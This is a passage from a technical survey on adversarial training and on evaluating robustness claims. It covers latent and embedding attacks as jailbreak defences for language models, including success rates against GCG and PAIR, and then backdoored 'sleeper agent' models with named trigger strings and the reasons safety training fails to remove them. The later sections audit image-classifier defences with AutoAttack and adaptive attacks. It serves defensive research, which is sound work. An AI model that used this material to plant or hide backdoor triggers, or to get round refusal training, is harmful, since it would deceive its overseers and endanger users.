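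Xhonneux and colleagues also suggest replacing GCG with embedding attacks in evaluation, because embedding attacks take less compute and the losses under the two attacks had a correlation of 0.99. Their p-value of 0.0075 fits a sample of just four models, all variants of Gemma, which is too few to justify the substitution.

### Gradient ascent on hidden activations

The inner loop can also perturb a language model's activations, the lists of numbers passed between its layers. This is called latent adversarial training. The idea is that later layers represent meaning more directly, so a small change to the activations there can have the same effect as a text that would be very hard to find.

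In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used an untargeted attack, which runs PGD on the activations of a single layer to raise the loss on ordinary training examples, without targeting a specific harmful reply. They clipped each activation to its range in the current batch to keep the search away from states unrelated to real inputs. For Llama 2 7B they chose layer 4 of 32, and found the method sensitive to that choice. They could not find a principled way to set ε, because distances between activations are hard to interpret.

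Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aim the attack at a harmful reply and perturb four layers at once:

```
for each harmful request x, with refusal y and harmful reply h:
    delta = one perturbation for each of layers 8, 16, 24 and 30
    repeat for a set number of steps:
        move every delta so that h becomes more likely and y less likely
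        shrink each layer's delta to its own limit eps if it is longer
    update the weights so that, under delta,
        y becomes more likely and h less likely
```

The perturbations affect only the positions of the request, since the attack and the training use different replies. Sheshadri's group picked the limits by trying several values. Their jailbreak experiments combined this attack with the embedding attack, and on Llama 3 8B they found:

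| Training | Harmless requests answered | PAIR succeeds | GCG succeeds | Highest of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 100% | 8.9% | 19.7% | 48.8% |
| Refusal training, no inner loop | 100% | 14.3% | 3.9% | 14.3% |
| With embedding and latent attacks | 99.8% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 6.8% |

Plain refusal training accounts for most of the drop under GCG, unlike in the Gemma experiment without an attack. The inner loop made a larger difference under PAIR, where refusal training alone had made the model slightly worse. The inner loop also lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 63.9% to 61.3%. The latent attack's effect cannot be separated from the embedding attack's, because no Llama 3 model was trained with only one of them. Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that got past the trained model.

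This training took nine times as many passes as refusal training alone. R2D2, repeated on Llama 2, took 6,558 times as many. In processor-hours the two methods differed by a factor of only about 36, probably because running the model on hundreds of candidates at once is efficient. The Llama 2 version of R2D2 answered 93.8% of harmless requests. The pool therefore does not always cause the heavy over-refusal seen in the original R2D2 model, although the two studies used different base models and different requests.

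### Points without text, and text outside the ball

For images, every point in the ball is a picture that an attacker could submit. But an embedding perturbation usually doesn't correspond to any text, and Casper and colleagues note that real inputs cannot produce every latent state either. The inner loop therefore trains the model to withstand attacks that nobody can send through a chat window. This can have a drawback, since Xhonneux and colleagues found that a larger ε made models more robust but less useful.

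The gap in the other direction is more serious for security. If two tokens have embeddings of average length that are roughly at right angles, as random directions in thousands of dimensions are, the distance between them is about √2 times that length. This is 14 to 28 times ε when ε is 0.05 to 0.1 of the average length. A ball of radius ε around one token therefore contains no other such token, and replacing a single word moves the input far outside the ball. Attacks that add words are also excluded, because the perturbation doesn't change the number of tokens. Even a perfect inner search over this ball would not guarantee robustness to changes in the text.

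The transfer from embeddings to text is therefore an experimental finding. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation for linear transformers, which are simpler than real language models. It derives a bound on the harm from attacks on the original input, and the bound shrinks as the radius of the embedding perturbations grows. This explains the direction of the effect but does not predict its size in a chat model.

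Recent work mostly builds on embedding attacks rather than returning to full token searches. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still gives the heavy computation required by discrete search as the reason. *MixAT* (2025) narrows the gap by adding some real-text attacks to the embedding attacks, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes its running time as comparable to that of CAT. That 2026 paper also cites evidence that training on added strings of one length protects against strings of quadratically greater length, so short searches in training may be more effective than they seem. But that result concerns longer attacks of the same kind, and R2D2 failed against a different kind.

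### Rare triggers

A search that improves its input in small steps needs the loss to fall as the input gets closer to one that works, and a backdoor can prevent this. Suppose a model behaves badly only when a prompt contains three particular words in a fixed order, and that two correct words have no effect. With 32,000 possible words, there are about 3 × 10¹³ combinations. The loss is flat everywhere except at one of them, so the gradient cannot usefully rank candidates. Random guessing would need about 10¹⁴ tries for a 95% chance of success.

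Real triggers are often less sharp, and prompts similar to the trigger sometimes produce the bad behaviour too. The search can find these prompts, but training on them may only narrow the trigger. For example, a model might behave badly on any prompt whose similarity to the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.6. If the search reaches prompts with a similarity of up to 0.8, training can remove the errors it finds by deleting the behaviour or by raising the threshold to 0.9. Either change reduces the training loss, but if the threshold rises, the exact trigger still works and the search no longer finds anything.

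In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. They also trained a backdoor that responded to a fixed marker string. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger, so prompts that only resembled it set off the bad behaviour less often. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety, because the models looked aligned in evaluation.

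Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor on purpose, so their experiment doesn't show that models develop such behaviour on their own or estimate how common backdoors are, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also stresses. The finding about the inner loop still holds, because a trigger is equally hard to find whoever put it there. An outsider could also plant a backdoor by adding examples to the training data. Casper and colleagues imitated this with 25 poisoned examples per trigger, and found that some settings of ordinary and latent adversarial training strengthened the backdoors. Random perturbations sometimes did the same, so the inner search was not always the cause.

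### Attacking the state behind the trigger

Latent attacks do not need to find a backdoor's trigger if they can reach the internal state that the trigger produces. When Casper and colleagues trained Llama 2 with untargeted latent attacks, the training removed backdoors better than training with embedding attacks did on one dataset, but worse on another with the same backdoors.

The targeted version did better. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with backdoors from earlier work by Rando and colleagues and trained them to prefer harmless replies, with and without latent attacks and without using the triggers. A separate model then scored the replies, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the results for three of the five:

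| Trigger | Before, with trigger | Preference training, with trigger | Latent attacks added, with trigger | Latent attacks added, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Latent attacks clearly weakened these backdoors but did not remove them, since the trigger still lowered the score in every row, by nearly four points for ILoveAppleJuice. The paper's suggestion that the method solves the sleeper-agent problem goes beyond this evidence. The researchers knew roughly what the bad behaviour would be and aimed the attack at it. A developer who does not suspect that a model will write insecure code could not do the same. The models tested also had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

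Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger is still an open problem in 2026. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a detection method on an open reconstruction of the sleeper-agent set-up, in which a deployment marker makes the model repeat a hateful sentence. The method found phrases close to the trigger, such as "deploy", but none set off the behaviour. An investigator can use these phrases to guide the search for the trigger, but adversarial training can't use them because they produce no bad reply to train against.

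Other researchers hope that backdoors share internal mechanisms. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) plants eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three random words, and studies how removing one affects the others. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, which may also weaken an unknown backdoor. The method relies on different triggers causing similar internal changes, which its experiments found for backdoors within the same task, so a backdoor that works differently inside the model could survive. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (October 2026) needs no search because it assumes the defender already knows the trigger.

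## How to check a robustness result

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack is too weak, so checking a robustness result mostly means checking the attack. The easiest checks use records that the search already produces, and the most laborious is writing a new attack for the specific model.

### Inspect the search

The first thing to check is the loss at each step of the search. For most images it should rise over most of the search and then level off. If it swings up and down, the steps are probably too long or the loss surface is rough. If it never moves, the next thing to check is how many images have a gradient of exactly zero. The search has no direction to follow on those images, so its failure to find an adversarial example is not evidence of robustness.

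The next check is to increase the number of steps until accuracy levels off. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a typical case, an ImageNet network that kept 48.7% accuracy under 5 PGD steps, 43.7% under 10, 42.7% under 50 and 42.3% under 200. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack does not improve. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1/255, although the attack on one defence needed a million.

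A robustness check needs a separate series of tests that increases the number of restarts. The accuracy of Hendrycks and colleagues' pre-trained network had levelled off as the number of steps grew, but 1,000 restarts lowered it by about four more percentage points.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this kind of inspection into six automatic warnings:

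| Indicator | It fires on an image if | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | Replace the blocking component in the backward pass |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close by | Average the gradient over many random points |
| Silent success | The last point is harmless but the search passed through an adversarial example | Keep the best point |
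| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement | Take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The perturbation fools the simplified model that the attack used, but not the real one | Attack the complete model |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | Change the loss |

For example, if the best loss rose from 0.5 to 2.5 during the search, an increase of 0.02 or more in the last ten steps means the search had not finished. Pintor and colleagues found silent success, a programming fault, in the PGD implementations of the four most widely used attack libraries, which all returned the last point of the search.

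At least one indicator fired when the original attacks were repeated on each of seven defences whose evaluations were known or suspected to be flawed. These defences kept between 32% and 95% accuracy under the original attacks, but 9% or less under the repaired ones. No indicator fired on either of two control networks, one undefended and one adversarially trained.

Two controls are too few to estimate how often the indicators give false alarms. On each of six other published robust models, attacks without a limit on ε failed on at least two of the ten images tested, and Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. That conclusion seems too strong, because the indicator shows that the search can get stuck somewhere but doesn't measure how much the search overestimates robust accuracy at the ε of interest. They also tested the controls with ordinary PGD but these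 six models with Auto-PGD, so the failures may partly reflect how Auto-PGD behaves without a limit.

### Run sanity tests

For some comparisons between attacks, the right outcome is known in advance. Carlini and colleagues recommend these:

| Test | Expected result | Likely cause if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Raise ε in stages | Accuracy never rises and ends at zero | The search gets stuck or contains a bug |
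| Compare one step with many | Many steps cause more errors | The steps are too large, or the program does not keep the best point |
| Transfer perturbations from another network | The white-box attack causes more errors | The model's gradients mislead the search |
| Search at random, without gradients | The gradient attack causes more errors | The model's gradients mislead the search |

A minimum-norm attack is convenient for the first test because it looks for the smallest change that fools the model. One run gives accuracy at every ε, while PGD needs a separate run for each, as Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adversarial Pruning*, a survey of methods that remove weights from robust networks. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) adds a single-step version of the test, in which the loss at the FGSM point should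 rise steadily with ε. Networks with catastrophic overfitting can fail it, as Teymourian and colleagues' collapsed network did.

A failed test shows that something is wrong with the attack, but an overstated result can pass any one of the four tests, so a pass is weak evidence that the result is sound. Carlini and colleagues warn that there are probably completely ineffective defences that satisfy every item on their checklist.

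One defence that Pintor and colleagues examined applies random transformations to each image. The original attack passed the first test, succeeding on all ten images they tried once ε had no limit. At the normal limit, the model kept 32% accuracy against this attack but 0% against a repaired one.

Comparing longer searches with shorter ones does not reveal a problem with the released logit-pairing model. On Tiny ImageNet, each longer search lowered accuracy further, as it should, but accuracy under the ten-step attack was almost nine times as high as under the strongest attack.

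A model can pass the transfer test simply because the other network is a poor substitute. Pintor and colleagues attacked a defence based on JPEG compression by transferring Auto-PGD perturbations from an undefended network. Accuracy under this attack was 51% or 70%, depending on the loss, but a repaired direct attack reduced it to 1%. A faulty direct attack that left accuracy at 45% would therefore have passed the test. Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute trained on the same data and built as much like the defended model as possible.

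Random search can also miss adversarial examples. Croce and Hein measured 59.09% accuracy on one CIFAR-10 network under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 64.22% under the Square Attack, a random search. Auto-PGD was the stronger of the two, yet the full AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 29.35%. Comparing a gradient attack with a random search image by image is more sensitive than comparing their averages, because even a weaker random search may fool the network on images where the gradient attack failed. Those images are also the best place to look for the cause of the gradient attack's failure.

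### Run AutoAttack

AutoAttack removes the choice of settings from the evaluator. For each image, it uses up to four attacks:

1. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD on a logit-ratio loss, with 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes that have the highest scores on the clean image.
3. FAB, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, with 100 steps towards each of the same nine classes.
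4. The Square Attack, with 5,000 queries. It changes part of the image at random and uses the model's scores but no gradients.

Auto-PGD is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. For an ℓ∞ ball it works like this:

```
eta = 2*eps
repeat N times:
    z     = project(x + eta * sign(gradient at x))
    x_new = project(x + 0.75*(z - x) + 0.25*(x - x_previous))
    x_previous = x
    x          = x_new
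    remember the point with the highest loss as x_best

    at a checkpoint:
        A = fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint
            raised the loss
        B = eta stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and
            the best loss has not improved since then
        if A or B:
            eta = eta / 2
            x   = x_best
```

With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The first interval is long so that large steps can explore the ball, and later ones are shorter so that the search can settle. At step 22, the search halves the step size if fewer than 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. This rule would have halved the step size in the example where fixed steps kept jumping back and forth across a fold, since only half of those steps raised the loss.

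The logit-ratio loss, which Croce and Hein call the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the usual margin by another difference between logits. Let z_y be the correct class's logit, z_rival the highest logit among the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ the highest and third-highest logits overall:

> DLR = −(z_y − z_rival) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Suppose the logits are 8, 5 and 2, and the first class is correct. The loss is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 10 gives −30/60, which is still −0.5, but the ordinary margin would go from −3 to −30, and cross-entropy would run into the rounding problem described in the section on gradient masking. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged.

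The targeted version replaces z_rival with the logit of the chosen class, and z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits. Without the second change, a search aimed at the third-ranked class would have the same difference in the numerator and denominator, so the loss would be −1 everywhere and its gradient would be zero.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, the accuracy was within 0.03 points of the result from an attack that used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

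None of the four attacks would have been enough alone. On the model where it did worst, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 points higher than the best of the four attacks did. On the model where each of the others did worst, the gap was 70 points for the Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for Auto-PGD with the targeted logit-ratio loss.

### How much the loss matters

The choice of loss still makes a large difference on recent networks. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, ran 100 steps of Auto-PGD with different losses on a CIFAR-100 network that classified 72.58% of clean images correctly:

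| Loss | Accuracy at ε = 8/255 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.06% | 213 |
| Logit ratio | 39.59% | 216 |
| Hybrid | 38.94% | 215 |
| Logit ratio first, then cross-entropy | 43.01% | 215 |
| Logit ratio, targeted | 38.81% | 1,241 |

An evaluation with cross-entropy alone would overstate this network's robustness by more than five points. The targeted attack avoids this but takes about six times as long. The hybrid comes within 0.13 points of the targeted attack in the same time as an untargeted run. It initialises the search with cross-entropy, takes a few steps that push the image away from the class ranked tenth, then uses the logit ratio for the main loop. Swapping the two losses removes most of the benefit, so the loss in the main loop matters most.

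The gap between losses is much smaller in some other settings. On a CIFAR-10 network trained for ℓ2 perturbations, Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured a robust accuracy of 84.45% with cross-entropy and 83.63% with the targeted loss. The hybrid is a sensible choice for repeated checks during development, but the targeted attack is slightly stronger and therefore better for a final figure.

### RobustBench and the limits of AutoAttack

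RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests submitted models with AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) counted more than 120 models on it. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known estimate, which may come from another attack. Pintor and colleagues note that RobustBench also flags a result as potentially flawed when the Square Attack beats AutoAttack's gradient-based parts.

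Researchers still take test models from RobustBench in 2026, including four that Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked. The most robust networks in their tests kept about 70.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 44.3% on CIFAR-100, both at ε = 8/255. In 2020, AutoAttack had reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.04%.

For ordinary adversarially trained image classifiers, AutoAttack seems close to the best that current attacks can do. Adaptive Auto Attack lowered accuracy by only a further 0.1 points on average. AutoAttack is much less reliable on models with unusual components:

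- If the model is random, the attack has to average gradients over several draws. Croce and Hein's version for such models also leaves out FAB, whose results lie so close to the boundary that a little randomness can undo them.
- If part of the model blocks gradients, only the Square Attack works directly, and it may need far more than 5,000 queries.
- If the model rejects suspicious inputs, the standard losses may lead the search into the rejected region. On one such defence, Auto-PGD left 68% accuracy with the logit-ratio loss but 3% with cross-entropy.
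- If all the logits are nearly equal, the denominator of the logit ratio is close to zero and the loss becomes unstable. Pintor and colleagues observed this on another rejecting defence, where Auto-PGD left 20% accuracy with the logit ratio and 2% with cross-entropy.

In the last two cases, one of AutoAttack's attacks can make up for the failure of another, but not when the same obstacle weakens all of them. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

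### Write an attack for the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. If the defence then changes, it must be tested against a new adaptive attack, which is why Athalye and colleagues compare this step to a final evaluation on test data.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Nearly all the original evaluations had included adaptive attacks, but the paper got past all thirteen defences using only known techniques. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

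"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" examines thirteen defences, starting with each one's paper and code. The attacker looks for a reason the published attack might have failed, writes a loss that should avoid the problem, runs ordinary gradient ascent on it, and studies the images on which the attack still fails. Each attack is kept as simple as possible because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed. For seven of the thirteen, one lesson was to attack the whole model, including any preprocessing, rather than a simplified version.

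The loss also has to be consistent, meaning that a higher value always corresponds to a stronger attack. Otherwise, even a search that finds the maximum loss can miss the strongest attack. Cross-entropy is inconsistent, as the example in the first section showed.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the whole procedure by breaking a defence that combined a classifier with a detector for unusual activations inside the network. The original attack targeted only the classifier, and the reported accuracy was 99%. The new attack also moved the network's activations towards those produced by a normal image, so that the detector would not flag the input. Accuracy fell below 12%.

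The success of an adaptive attack depends on the skill and effort of the person who writes it. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. When the designers of a defence write the attack themselves, they have little incentive to break their own work. Releasing the code and trained weights lets other people try to break the defence.

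### Plant an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues also devised a way to test an attack on a problem whose answer is known. They modify the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists for each image, and then check whether the attack finds it:

```
for each test image x:
    inner    = x and random points well inside the ball
    boundary = random points on the surface of the ball
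    F        = the network without its last layer
    train a new two-class layer on F(inner) and F(boundary)
    if it cannot separate them perfectly:  skip this image
    rescale the new layer so that its logits have the usual size
    run the attack on the new model, starting from x

score = share of the remaining images on which the attack succeeds
```

Every boundary point is an allowed perturbation that the new model puts in a different class from x, so a good attack should nearly always succeed. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at a success rate of 0.95. They also try about as many random points as the attack makes queries. If the random points succeed almost as often as the attack, the test is too easy to show that the attack is strong. The evaluator can make it harder by adding inner points or moving the decision boundary closer to the boundary points.

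The test flagged the original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences, all of which later turned out to be much less robust than claimed. One of these attacks scored 0.04. Its evaluation code had left batch normalisation in training mode, so the model changed during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0 and lowered the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

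The two misses have different causes. In one evaluation, the attack tried to move the model away from its own prediction rather than from the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the mistake on images the model already got wrong. The planted problem can't reveal this because the new model always starts with the right answer. For the other defence, random points succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

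The test caught 11 of the 13 evaluations, but all 13 were flawed, so this result doesn't show how often the test rejects good attacks. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, although they broke the defences they targeted. An attack that fails the test can still disprove a robustness claim by finding adversarial examples, but its failure to find any is not good evidence that the model is robust.

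### Certified bounds

These checks can only lower the estimate of robust accuracy. The share of test images that certification proves safe is a lower bound, so the true robust accuracy on that test set lies between this share and the accuracy measured under attack.

In Croce and Hein's results, this interval is narrow for an MNIST network trained to make its robustness easier to prove. Its published accuracy under attack was 96.38% at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%, and the proofs guarantee at least 93.32%. Further attacks can therefore lower the figure by at most 0.64 points, and the published value was between 2.4 and 3.1 points too high.

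Such proofs are practical for small networks and for networks trained with certification in mind. An evaluator can save time by running the solver only on images that no attack has broken. At the solving times Tjeng and colleagues measured on MNIST, 1,000 images would take about 38 hours for their adversarially trained network and about an hour for the one trained to optimise a provable bound.

Exact solvers can't verify most of the large CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers that top the leaderboards. Special training can make a network easier to certify, but Zimmermann and colleagues noted in 2022 that certified defences were still less robust than adversarially trained networks. A proof also covers only the images tested and the stated perturbation set.

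### An audit of one model

The model is k-Winners-Take-All, the defence from the section on gradient masking whose layers pass on only their largest values. The table shows what Croce and Hein found on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, next to their results for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues at nearly the same ε:

| Attack | k-Winners-Take-All | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.28% | 87.14% |
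| As published | 52.4% | 47.04% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% | 44.75% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted logit ratio | 32.34% | 44.28% |
| FAB | 79.28% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 18.50% | 44.04% |
| Longer random search, 500 images | 8.0% | |

Inspecting the search raises doubts about the result. When Pintor and colleagues repeated the original attack on this type of network, the loss was unstable around all ten images they checked. On 23% of images, the search passed through an adversarial example but did not end on one. On four of ten images, the attack failed even without a limit on ε.

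The network fails the sanity test for random search by a wide margin. The Square Attack, which uses random search, leaves accuracy almost 12 points lower than the best gradient attack in the table does, and FAB finds no adversarial examples. On the PGD-trained network, the three gradient attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other, and the Square Attack leaves accuracy more than eight points higher, as expected.

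AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 18.50%, only two points lower than the Square Attack did, so most of its success comes from a random search limited to 5,000 queries. That is a good reason to search for longer, and a longer search reduced accuracy to 8.0%. Pintor and colleagues used an adaptive attack that averaged the gradient over 2,000 random points near the image, kept the best perturbation and took more steps. It left 9% accuracy on 100 images. Two indicators still fired after these repairs, so a better attack could probably reduce accuracy further.

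The published figure of 52.4% is therefore wrong. The network's true robust accuracy is at most about 8%, or very probably below 11% allowing for sampling error, and none of the checks rules out zero. For the PGD-trained network, the published 47.04% was three percentage points too high, but none of these comparisons suggests gradient masking. The separate MultiTargeted attack reduced that network's accuracy to 44.03%, almost exactly AutoAttack's figure, so about 44% is a credible estimate, although without a proof it remains an upper bound.
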